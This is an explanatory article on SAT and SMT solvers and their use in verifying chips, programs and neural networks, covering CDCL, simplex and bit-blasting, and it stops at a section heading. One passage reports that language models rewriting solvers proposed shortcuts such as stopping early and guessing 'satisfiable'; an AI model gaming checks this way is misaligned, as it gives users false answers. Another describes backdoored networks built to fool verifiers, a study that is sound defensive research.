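# SAT and SMT solvers in the verification of programs, hardware and neural networks

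## What does a solver decide, and how does that show that a system is safe?

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, machine words, arrays or functions. Engineers use both to find faults in chips and programs, or to prove that a certain fault cannot occur, and researchers have extended the method to neural networks. In each case, they write one formula that describes both the system and the fault. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a run in which the fault happens. If no such values exist, the system as described is free of that fault.

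People wanted to prove programs correct before solvers existed. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes how Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short program for the factorial function always stops with the right result. He proved a small statement about each instruction, then joined the statements into a proof about the whole program. Turing worked by hand, whereas solvers automate the search inside such proofs, on formulas far too long for anyone to read.

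### Formulas, clauses and theories

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses. Most SAT solvers expect CNF. This costs little, because a standard translation turns any Boolean formula into a CNF formula of similar size that has a solution exactly when the original has one. Here is a formula with three clauses:

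```
(x or y)
and (not x or y)
and (not y or z)
```

Setting y and z to true satisfies all three clauses whatever x is, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, (not y or not z), makes it unsatisfiable. The first two clauses can both hold only if y is true, since x cannot be both true and false. With y true, z must be true to satisfy the third clause and false to satisfy the fourth, so no assignment works. SAT, the Boolean satisfiability problem, is the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

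Programs and networks compute with numbers, which are awkward to spell out in true and false. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, allows conditions on numbers to stand where Boolean variables stood:

```
x ≥ 3
and 2x + 2y ≤ 9
and (y ≥ 2 or x = 2y)
```

If y were at least 2, then 2x + 2y would be at least 10, which would violate the second line. So x = 2y must hold. The second line then gives y ≤ 1.5 and the first gives y ≥ 1.5, so the only solution is x = 3 and y = 1.5. The formula is therefore satisfiable over the real numbers but not over the integers. The answer depends on the theory, which fixes what values the variables range over and what symbols like + and ≤ mean.

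### Asking for a violation

The properties that people want to verify usually begin with "for every input", and nobody can test every input. But such a property is false exactly when some input gives a bad output, and whether such an input exists is the kind of question a solver can answer. The engineer therefore describes the system in a formula, adds the negation of the property, and gives the result, called the query, to the solver.

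Albarghouthi's textbook has a very small example. The program adds 1 to its input x and returns the result r. The precondition, which limits the inputs, is x ≤ 0.1. The postcondition, which the output must meet, is r ≤ 1. The query keeps the precondition and the program and negates the postcondition:

```
x ≤ 0.1
and r = x + 1
and r > 1
```

The values x = 0.1 and r = 1.1 satisfy the query, so they are a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. If the engineer relaxes the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1, the last line of the query becomes r > 1.1, and no value of x satisfies the query. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", which shows that the property holds for infinitely many inputs, more than any amount of testing could cover.

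Neural networks can be treated the same way. Solvers best handle ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer often leaves out the max. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function. For example, with one input x, a layer of two units can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them gives the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines that meet in a bend. A network with more units can have more bends.

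Such a network is simpler than an ordinary program in that it has no loops, but the max in each unit makes it hard for a solver. Each max puts an "or" into the formula: either z is at least 0 and the output is z, or z is at most 0 and the output is 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these "or"s as the reason general-purpose SMT solvers soon have too many cases to handle.

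The best-known test case is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid collisions. It takes in the distance to an intruding aircraft, both speeds, two angles and the previous action, scores each possible manoeuvre, and picks the one with the lowest score. One property, which Albarghouthi takes from work by Guy Katz and colleagues, covers a slow, distant intruder. If the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed at least 1,145 and the intruder's at most 60, then the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. The query consists of the network's equations, those three conditions, and the negated property, which is a score of 1,500 or more. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes combining the network with the negated property as the common core of the SMT-based methods, and credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification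 method for neural networks.

The method works only if the negation of the property can be written in the solver's input language. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) makes this explicit for solvers that accept linear and ReLU constraints, where the negated property must also be written as such constraints. A bound on a score can be written this way, but no one has found a formal language that can express "recognises cats correctly".

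### A proof about the model

An "unsatisfiable" answer is a proof about the formula, and it applies to the real system only as far as the formula describes that system accurately. For example, the query x + 1 ≤ x is unsatisfiable over the integers, which proves that adding 1 always makes an integer larger. But an 8-bit machine word can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, and 255 + 1 wraps around to 0, so the same query has a solution over machine words. An engineer who models a program's variables as mathematical integers can therefore get a valid proof that does not hold for the program as it actually runs. SMT solvers have a theory of machine words for this reason.

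Neural networks have a similar gap, and it is harder to close. Verifiers mostly treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and changing the order of the additions can also change a result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden part that detects the precision or the order of operations and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Somebody has to plant such a backdoor, so the result applies most directly to networks from an untrusted source. They also cite work in which reordering the operations was enough, without a backdoor, to produce inputs that fool a network.

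The property can also fail to capture what we want from the system. Turing could prove that a program computes the factorial because mathematics defines the factorial. There is no such definition of a cat in a picture, so verifiers of image networks check partial properties. The most common is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For example, changing each pixel of a given picture by at most 0.1 must not change its label. For safety properties, which rule out "bad" states, someone who knows the application has to define what counts as bad. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification. That seems right for neural networks, because a network can satisfy every specified property and still fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

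### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Szász and colleagues define completeness slightly differently, as reporting every true property as true. They point out that a program that searches for counterexamples, and reports "true" whenever it finds none, is complete in this sense. Such a program is not sound. Soundness alone is just as easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" never makes a false claim.

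A verifier that is both sound and complete returns either a proof or a counterexample. Many useful tools keep soundness but give up completeness. They quickly compute rough bounds on what the system can do, and return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to decide. For some theories, completeness is impossible. For example, no algorithm can decide every formula about integers that contains multiplication of variables. Soundness is also relative to the model. Some of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues misled were sound for the real-valued network.

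### What an answer costs

A formula with n Boolean variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. A solver could try them all, but for 100 variables, at a billion assignments per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, recalls a faster algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three variables. Its running time grows like φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. At a billion steps per second, it would take about 25,000 years for 100 variables.

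Complexity theory sorts problems by this kind of growth. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares such problems to Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full grid takes seconds. SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether an assignment makes every clause in the formula true.

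A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, even when restricted to 3-SAT, and so is the verification of ReLU networks. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives this consequence as a better reason to believe that P and NP differ than the long record of failed attempts on SAT. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but the question was still open at the end of November 2026.

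In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n · log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This changes nothing for people who use solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm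 will ever beat CDCL (conflict-driven clause learning), the search method of practical SAT solvers, which turns each dead end into a new clause.

Those solvers routinely settle formulas from industry with far more than 100 variables, and many of these formulas have millions. NP-completeness concerns the hardest formulas of each size, and formulas from real chips and programs are apparently not among the hardest, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

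The definition of NP requires short evidence that can be checked easily only for the answer "satisfiable", and a solution to the formula provides it. A proof of safety needs the answer "unsatisfiable", for which nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is always short. The field of proof complexity studies how long such evidence has to be.

### One technology, three uses

Model checking treats a chip or program as a system that moves from state to state, and the query describes a sequence of steps that ends in a bad state. Symbolic execution follows the paths through a program with symbols in place of concrete inputs, and its query describes an input that takes a given path and triggers an error there. In neural network verification, the query describes an input from a given region for which the network produces a forbidden output. Writing these formulas well takes much of the skill. In all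 three cases, the solver returns either a counterexample or "unsatisfiable".

University courses group the techniques in this way too. *SAT and SMT Solvers* (Ganesh, 2026), the syllabus of a graduate course at Georgia Tech, lists symbolic execution and testing, model checking, and neural network verification as applications, after parts on theory and the solvers' algorithms. Ganesh led the development of solvers including STP and MapleSAT (Georgia Tech, *Vijay Ganesh, Professor of Computer Science*). At the Hebrew University, a master's course on software analysis under Guy Katz, of the aircraft example, covers the same three techniques along with deductive reasoning. According to its description, the correctness of software is undecidable in general, but the course teaches methods that work in many practical cases.

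Neural networks are the newest of these applications, and not every course covers them. Stanford's *Introduction to Automated Reasoning* (2026) schedules one lecture on model checking and one on symbolic execution, but none on neural networks. Princeton's *Automated Reasoning about Software* (2025) schedules none either, although the 2024 edition did. Ganesh's weekly plan includes them only in week 16, under "more applications or other topics".

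Ganesh's part on theory includes proof complexity, which matters for the applications because a solver cannot quickly refute a formula that has no short proof of unsatisfiability under the rules the solver follows. This is true whether the formula came from a chip, a program or a network.

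## How does a SAT solver search and learn from dead ends?

CDCL works only on clauses, but chip designs come as circuits of logic gates, and conditions in programs come as nested expressions. Multiplying these out, as in school algebra, gives CNF, but the result can be enormous. For example, the formula (x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (x₃₀ and y₃₀) is true when at least one of the 30 pairs has both variables true. Each clause of the multiplied-out formula contains one variable from every pair, so there are 2³⁰ clauses, more than a billion.

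Grigori Tseitin's translation, from the 1960s, avoids this by giving the output of every gate its own variable. A few clauses then tie that variable to the gate's inputs. For a gate g that computes "x and y", they are:

```
(not g or x)
and (not g or y)
and (g or not x or not y)
```

The first two clauses make both inputs true whenever g is true, and the third makes g true whenever both inputs are. Other gates work the same way, and a final clause with a single variable requires the output of the whole circuit to be true. This encoding adds 31 variables, but the formula with 30 pairs now needs only 122 clauses: 3 for each "and" gate, 31 for the "or" gate that joins them, and the final one.

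Hardware engineers use this translation to check that an optimised circuit still computes the same function as the original. They feed both circuits the same inputs, add a gate that is true when the outputs differ, and have the solver look for an input that makes that gate true. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, built 292 such formulas from parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They found that 272 were unsatisfiable, which means the two circuits in each of those pairs are equivalent.

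### Guessing and backtracking

A literal is a variable or a negated variable. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Unit propagation applies this rule until nothing more follows, and solvers spend most of their time on it. One forced value often forces others, so a single guess can determine the values of thousands of variables.

The older search method, DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), combines propagation with guessing. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value and propagates. If all the literals in some clause become false, which is called a conflict, the solver undoes the latest guess and tries the opposite value. If both values fail, it returns to the previous guess. The search always ends, either with a solution or with every possibility ruled out.

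DPLL's weakness is that it keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a large formula contains these five clauses, and that a variable d occurs only in other clauses, which have nothing to do with them:

```
(not a or b)
and (not a or c)
and (not b or not c)
and (a or e)
and (a or not e)
```

The first three clauses cannot all hold if a is true, and the last two cannot both hold if a is false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If DPLL guesses d first, it finds that a can be neither true nor false, so it flips d and repeats the same work. With 20 irrelevant variables guessed before a, it could refute the same five clauses about a million times.

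### Learning a clause

CDCL begins the same way. The solver guesses that d is true, at decision level 1, and then that a is true, at level 2. Propagation gives b from the first clause and c from the second, which makes the third clause false. But the solver has also recorded which clause forced each value. These records form the implication graph, in which arrows lead to each forced value from the values that forced it. Arrows run from a to b and c, and from b and c to the conflict, but none run from d.

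The solver works backwards through this graph with the resolution rule. From two clauses "A or x" and "B or not x", where A and B stand for any further literals, the rule derives "A or B". This is valid because x is either true or false: if it is false, A must hold, and if it is true, B must. The analysis starts from the violated clause and takes two steps:

```
(not b or not c)  with  (not a or c)  gives  (not a or not b)
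(not a or not b)  with  (not a or b)  gives  (not a)
```

The solver adds the clause (not a) to the formula. It then jumps back to the point before any guess, undoing both d and a, because the new clause holds whatever d is. With a false, the fourth clause forces e to be true, which violates the fifth. This conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has had to try setting a to true only once.

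In general the analysis stops as soon as the clause contains exactly one literal from the current decision level. The variable in that literal is the first unique implication point: every path in the graph from the latest guess to the conflict passes through it, and no other such point lies closer to the conflict. In the example it was the guess a itself, but often it isn't. Take another three clauses:

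```
(not p or q)
and (not q or not u or r)
and (not q or not r)
```

Suppose the solver guesses u, then an unrelated v, then p. Propagation then makes q and r true, which violates the last clause. One resolution step on r produces (not q or not u). Only q in this clause belongs to the current decision level, so the analysis stops. Continuing back to the guess p would give (not p or not u), which is weaker because other clauses might make q true without p.

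The solver now jumps back to the level of u, the highest earlier level that occurs in the learned clause, and skips v. This is called backjumping. There the new clause immediately forces q to be false, and the first clause then forces p to be false too.

Every learned clause can be derived by resolution from the clauses the solver already had, and so from the original formula. Adding it therefore cannot exclude any solution. If a conflict occurs with no guesses left, the same analysis ends in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, and the whole derivation is a refutation of the formula. For the five clauses above, the refutation has four steps: the two shown, one that resolves (a or e) with (a or not e) to get (a), and one that resolves (a) with (not a). A solver can write its learned clauses to a file for an independent program to check. Because a CDCL search on an unsatisfiable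 formula produces a resolution refutation, the search cannot be shorter than the shortest such refutation.

Some solvers also use methods other than resolution before the search begins. For example, if exchanging two variables leaves a formula unchanged, any solution that gives them different values can be paired with one that swaps those values. A preprocessor may add a clause that keeps only one solution from each pair. The clause doesn't follow from the formula, but adding it never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

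### Making the search fast

*Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) dates the first CDCL solvers to the mid-1990s. Clause learning alone would not have made them practical on large formulas. A course script from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics calls the two-watched-literal scheme the most important data structure in an implementation. The solver watches two literals in each clause that are not false. As long as neither becomes false, the clause cannot force an assignment, so the solver does not need to check it. Most assignments therefore require checking only a small part of the formula.

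The choice of the next variable also matters a great deal. In the standard scheme, VSIDS, each variable has a score that rises when it takes part in a conflict, while all scores steadily decay. The solver picks the variable with the highest score, which keeps the search near the clauses involved in recent conflicts. In the example with d, a solver that had already met conflicts involving a would tend to try a first.

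Solvers also restart often. A restart drops all current guesses but keeps the learned clauses and the scores, so the next attempt begins with better information about which variables matter. Without restarts, a poor early guess can keep the search in a useless region for a long time. A long run can produce millions of learned clauses, and each one slows propagation, so the solver regularly deletes those that seem least useful. Deletion cannot make an answer wrong, because the original clauses already imply the learned ones, but it can slow the solver down if it has to learn a clause again.

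### What the competitions measure

The SAT Competition tests solvers on a new selection of formulas each year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 sequential solvers, which had 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327, and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. The competition ranks solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. MallobSat won the parallel track, solving 337 formulas in at most 1,000 seconds each.

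For 2026, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind Mallob, gives these results:

| Track | Winner | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick (only qualified entrant) | 200 s | 301 |

The formulas were different, so the lower counts do not mean that solvers got worse. The table does show that extra hardware helps little on the hardest formulas. The 32-core track allows 6.4 times as much total processor time per formula as the sequential track, and its winner solved 24 more formulas. The cloud track allows five times as much as the 32-core track, and its winner solved only one more. Using 800 cores does give a faster answer. The sequential winner and mallob-quick both use Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries and adds clauses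 of the mirror-image kind.

These counts also don't measure the share of industrial problems that a solver can handle, because the competition favors hard formulas. The 2026 SAT Competition call requires each team in the main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must be ones that MiniSat, an older solver, cannot solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour. These rules leave little room for formulas that take two seconds, as many queries from real tools do. Some formulas in the 2025 contest were also so large that solvers ran out of memory just reading them.

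For verification, results on unsatisfiable formulas matter most, and the overall winner of a competition may not be the best on them. AE-Kissat-MAB won in 2025 because of its results on satisfiable formulas, solving 173 compared with Kissat-public's 163. It solved 154 unsatisfiable formulas, fewer than the 161 solved by CaDiCaL-SC2025, which won that category.

### Solvers written by AI

Language models helped develop the solver AE-Kissat-MAB. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how three models took turns analysing strategies, proposing new ones and writing the code. They mainly changed one function in an existing solver, Kissat. This function runs at restarts and helps choose between branching rules.

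In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let models rewrite whole solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and went through 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing on that year's 400 formulas. They then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 formulas, which had not been used during development. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB on the same machines.

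Yu and colleagues still wrote the evaluation software themselves, along with a set of starting rules that included a ban on answers without proof. In a trial of 20 rounds without those rules, seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the models' ideas were shortcuts, such as stopping early and guessing "satisfiable". It is also unclear what made the final solvers better, because the changes ran to more than 10,000 lines and were too entangled to test one by one.

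Green and colleagues asked a coding agent to write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, where the formulas in a family share an origin. Each solver cost about $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. On formulas the agent had not seen, these solvers beat the best of four recent competition winners in 121 families, and were on average five times as fast, including the time to check answers. A general solver built from more than a hundred earlier prototypes won the 2026 competition's track for satisfiable formulas.

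The specialists use known algorithms, and only 16% rely on CDCL alone. Many recover the original problem from its clauses. One specialist recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. This is much quicker than deriving the contradiction clause by clause, but it works only on that kind of problem. Almost all the specialists first check that a formula has the expected structure.

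So far the gains have not carried over to program verification. Green and colleagues put specialists into CBMC, which checks C programs, and Kani, which checks Rust programs. On 15 new C tasks, CBMC's usual solvers finished all 15, while the specialist finished 13 with proof checking and was much slower on those. One reason is that such tools can send a series of related queries to a solver that keeps its learned clauses between queries, and the specialists cannot yet keep theirs. Results were better for circuit comparison, where the specialist was 2.8 times as fast as the standard tool on 32 new comparisons from four designs, or 1.2 times as fast with proof checking.

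No person wrote this code, but its users need only trust the checker. When Green and colleagues ran the specialists on other families, the checkers rejected seven answers. Six were correct, but a bug in the proof-checking software caused their rejection. The seventh was a real error from a solver that sometimes lost a minus sign when a clause took up more than 64 kilobytes in the file.

### Why are industrial formulas often easy?

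The size of a formula is a poor guide to its difficulty. In one of Green and colleagues' benchmarks, a solver must decide whether 17 to 25 pigeons fit into 6 to 9 holes of limited capacity, when there is always one more pigeon than the holes can hold. The simplest encoding needs at most 225 variables, yet Green and colleagues could make these formulas hard for competition-winning solvers that handle millions of variables in other problems. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (Ganesh and Vardi, 2020) discusses this puzzle, for which researchers have proposed several explanations.

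The oldest predictor of how hard a formula is to solve is its number of clauses per variable. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, show the classic pattern for random formulas. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly all formulas are satisfiable and a solution is easy to find. Contradictions appear quickly when there are many, and solving takes the most effort in between, near 4.26. This pattern is well established for random 3-SAT, but we can infer little from it about industrial formulas, whose clauses are far from random and vary in length.

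Treewidth measures how far a formula's variables are from being connected like a tree, where two variables are connected if they share a clause. Some algorithms provably take time exponential only in the treewidth, not in the number of variables. Many industrial formulas have a treewidth too large for this guarantee to be useful, but CDCL still solves them.

A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once they have values, propagation settles everything else. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, trying about a million combinations of values for those 20 is enough. Researchers have found small backdoors in formulas from planning and hardware. A small backdoor means that a short search exists, but a solver would still have to find the backdoor among the million variables, and nobody has proved that activity scores guide it to the right ones.

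Other researchers point to community structure. In many industrial formulas the variables form clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between them, much as a chip consists of modules. In some experiments solvers finish faster on more clustered formulas, and clustering fits the way conflict scores keep the search in one area. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding a small, very hard formula inside one cluster makes the whole formula hard while leaving it just as clustered.

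When a CDCL solver quickly proves an industrial formula unsatisfiable, its run is itself a short refutation, so saying that such formulas have short refutations doesn't explain why they are easy. We still need to explain why those refutations exist and why solvers find them. I would guess that design practice is part of the reason, because engineers build systems they can understand and a correct design often has a fairly short reason for being correct, but this is hard to test.

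Selection probably also contributes to CDCL's speed on industrial formulas. The same problem can be easy or hard depending on how it is written in clauses. In the pigeon benchmark, one encoding of the capacity limits gave the competition winners their best times, while the simplest encoding gave some of their worst. Engineers who depend on a solver learn which encodings work and abandon those on which it never finishes, and solver developers tune their programs on the formulas that engineers send them. Nobody has yet found a measure that is small for most industrial formulas and provably guarantees that CDCL is fast when it is small.

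## How do SMT solvers reason about numbers, machine words and functions?

A CDCL search treats x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2 as two unrelated Boolean variables and may set both to true. SMT solvers rule that out in two main ways. The lazy design handles the arithmetic in a separate procedure, the theory solver, which the SAT solver calls during its search. The eager design translates the whole formula into clauses before the search starts.

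### The lazy design

The usual lazy design is CDCL(T), where T stands for the theory. Older texts call it DPLL(T). Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, illustrates it with this formula:

```
(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1)
and y ≥ 0
and x + y ≤ −1
```

The formula contains four atoms, which are conditions without "and", "or" or "not". The solver replaces them, in order, with the Boolean variables a, b, c and d, so the SAT part works on (a or b) and c and d.

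Suppose the SAT solver first makes a, c and d true and b false. The theory solver checks the corresponding conditions together and finds a conflict, because the sum of x and y cannot be −1 or less if both are at least 0. It returns the clause (not a or not c or not d), which the SAT solver adds to the formula.

In the second round, c and d are still true, so the new clause forces a to be false, and (a or b) then forces b to be true. Now 2x + y must be at least 1. Doubling the last condition gives 2x + 2y ≤ −2, so y would have to be −3 or less, which contradicts y ≥ 0. The theory solver returns the clause (not b or not c or not d). No assignment now satisfies all the clauses, so the original formula is unsatisfiable.

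The clause from the first round leaves out b because b played no part in the conflict. Leaving out such atoms matters a great deal in large formulas, because a clause with three atoms excludes every assignment that contains the same conflict, rather than the single assignment that a clause listing every atom would exclude. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura report that their own tools improved dramatically once these explanations were minimal.

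In practice, solvers check the arithmetic on partial assignments as well as complete ones. The theory solver can also report consequences. For example, once x ≥ 5 is true, x ≥ 3 must be true. Finding every such consequence takes too long. In Dutertre and de Moura's tests, a quick search that missed some consequences worked better than either an exhaustive search or no search.

### Simplex

For linear arithmetic over the real numbers, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex algorithm. Dutertre and de Moura published the version that most SMT solvers adopted in 2006. Their small example amounts to four conditions:

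```
x ≤ −4
x ≥ −8
−x + y ≤ 1
x + y ≥ −3
```

The solver first introduces a variable for each of the two sums, s₁ = −x + y and s₂ = x + y. These equations form the tableau. Every condition is now a bound on a single variable, such as s₁ ≤ 1. The solver keeps a current value for each variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may break some bounds, in which case the algorithm tries to repair the values.

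| Bounds so far | Tableau | x | y | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | s₁ = −x + y, s₂ = x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 ≤ x ≤ −4 | unchanged | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| also s₁ ≤ 1 | y = x + s₁, s₂ = 2x + s₁ | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

The value of s₁ is 4, which violates the bound s₁ ≤ 1, so the solver must lower it. In the row s₁ = −x + y, raising x would lower s₁, but x is already at its upper bound. Lowering y would also lower s₁, and y has no bounds. The solver therefore performs a pivot. It solves the row for y, substitutes the result into the other row, and sets s₁ to 1.

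The last condition is s₂ ≥ −3, but s₂ is −7. In the row s₂ = 2x + s₁, s₂ can rise only if x or s₁ rises, and both are at their upper limits. The four conditions therefore have no common solution. In general, the solver keeps repairing violated bounds until none are left or it finds a row in which the violation cannot be repaired. A fixed rule for choosing among the candidate variables prevents it from repeating the same steps forever.

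Earlier solvers added a row for each new condition and removed it when the search backtracked. In this version, only pivoting changes the equations, and backtracking just restores old bounds. Dutertre and de Moura's prototype solved 1,281 of 1,343 test formulas within an hour each, compared with 1,114 for the next best tool, Yices, which the two had also helped to write. By 2013, nearly every leading solver used the algorithm for linear arithmetic, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, extends it to ReLU units.

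### Farkas' lemma

The failed row also contains a short proof that the conditions conflict. The coefficients of x and s₁ in it are 2 and 1, and s₂ itself counts once. Multiplying the three conditions by these numbers and adding them up, with x + y ≥ −3 rewritten as −x − y ≤ 3, gives:

```
2 × (x ≤ −4)        2x      ≤ −8
1 × (−x + y ≤ 1)    −x + y  ≤  1
1 × (−x − y ≤ 3)    −x − y  ≤  3
sum                  0      ≤ −4
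```

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof always exists. It states that a finite list of linear inequalities of the form "sum ≤ number" has no real solution exactly when they can be multiplied by numbers that are zero or positive and added up to give 0 ≤ c for some negative c. Reaching 0 ≤ c rules out a solution because any solution would also have to satisfy the sum. The harder part of the lemma is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. Simplex finds them as it searches.

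These multipliers are called a Farkas certificate. Only the conditions with nonzero multipliers go into the clause for the SAT solver, so x ≥ −8 is left out here. With d variables, a failed row involves at most d + 1 conditions. Anyone can check the certificate by multiplication and addition, without trusting the program that found it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to certify answers about neural networks.

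Most SMT solvers run simplex on exact fractions, and Monniaux notes that in verification problems the numerators and denominators usually stay small enough for ordinary machine integers. When they grow larger, the solver becomes very slow. Floating-point arithmetic avoids this growth, but rounding can produce a false conflict, so the solver should recompute the failed row exactly before relying on the conflict.

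### Integers and missing conditions

Simplex may return fractions where a program needs integers. The numeric formula in the introduction has one real solution, x = 3 and y = 1.5. An integer solver adds the clause (y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 2), which excludes 1.5 but no integer. It then tries each case and finds no solution, because 1.5 was the only possible value of y. The formula therefore has no integer solution.

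This method, called branch and bound, may never finish when the variables have no bounds. For example, the equation 3x − 3y = 1 has no integer solution, because 3 divides the left side but not the right. Yet some fractional solution remains after every split. Solvers therefore add inequalities, called cuts, that remove fractional solutions and keep all the integer ones.

Branching introduces conditions that the original formula did not contain. Basic CDCL(T) never does this, and Monniaux shows how slow that can make it. Suppose a job has n stages, each with two possible routes: one lasts up to 2 minutes and then up to 3, the other up to 3 and then up to 2. The solver must prove that the job can't last more than 5n minutes. This is obvious to a person, since each stage takes at most 5, but "this stage takes at most 5 minutes" is not an atom in the formula. Every conflict that the theory solver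 finds depends on one route through all n stages, so each clause it returns excludes only one of 2ⁿ combinations. With 30 stages, the solver needs more than a billion clauses, whichever variables it picks first. Proof complexity describes this limit using a proof system called Res(T), which combines resolution with clauses from the theory.

MCSAT (model-constructing satisfiability calculus) avoids the problem by assigning values to numerical variables during the search and creating new conditions when it gets stuck. For example, suppose a job with three stages starts at time 0 and has to end at minute 16 or later. MCSAT tries one route through the last stage and derives the condition that the stage must begin at minute 11 or later. The other route gives the same result, so the solver keeps that condition and discards the routes. The same reasoning gives minute 6 for the second stage and minute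 1 for the first, which contradicts the start at 0. The work grows in proportion to the number of stages. However, a solver that can create new conditions freely may keep creating them forever.

### Machine words as circuits

Machine words suit the eager design, because a word is just a row of bits. Translating operations on words into operations on bits is called bit-blasting. To add two 4-bit words, the solver builds the circuit that a chip would use. At each position it adds a bit a, a bit b and the carry c from the position to the right. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the next carry k is 1 when at least two of them are. Six clauses define k:

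```
(not a or not b or k)
and (not a or not c or k)
and (not b or not c or k)
and (a or b or not k)
and (a or c or not k)
and (b or c or not k)
```

Eight more clauses define the sum bit. The rightmost position needs only seven clauses because it has no incoming carry. The leftmost needs eight because its outgoing carry is dropped, which makes the result wrap around as it does in real hardware. The whole addition takes 43 clauses and 15 variables.

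A 64-bit addition built this way takes 883 clauses. Multiplication by the school method computes a row of products for each bit of one factor and then adds the rows, which takes about 34,000 clauses at 64 bits. Solvers can handle far larger formulas, but multipliers are hard for their size. Most output bits depend on many input bits through long chains of additions, and a CDCL solver finds few short clauses that summarise the intermediate steps. At 32 bits, plain bit-blasting usually fails to prove even that x times y equals y times x.

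Good solvers simplify the formula before they translate it. If they always write the factors of a product in the same order, x times y and y times x become identical, and the solver no longer has to prove them equal. This doesn't help when two multipliers have different circuit designs. Researchers are trying algebra for such cases, and the SMT Workshop's *Program* for July 2026 lists an invited talk by Daniela Kaufmann on combining algebra with SAT solving.

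### Functions, arrays and combined theories

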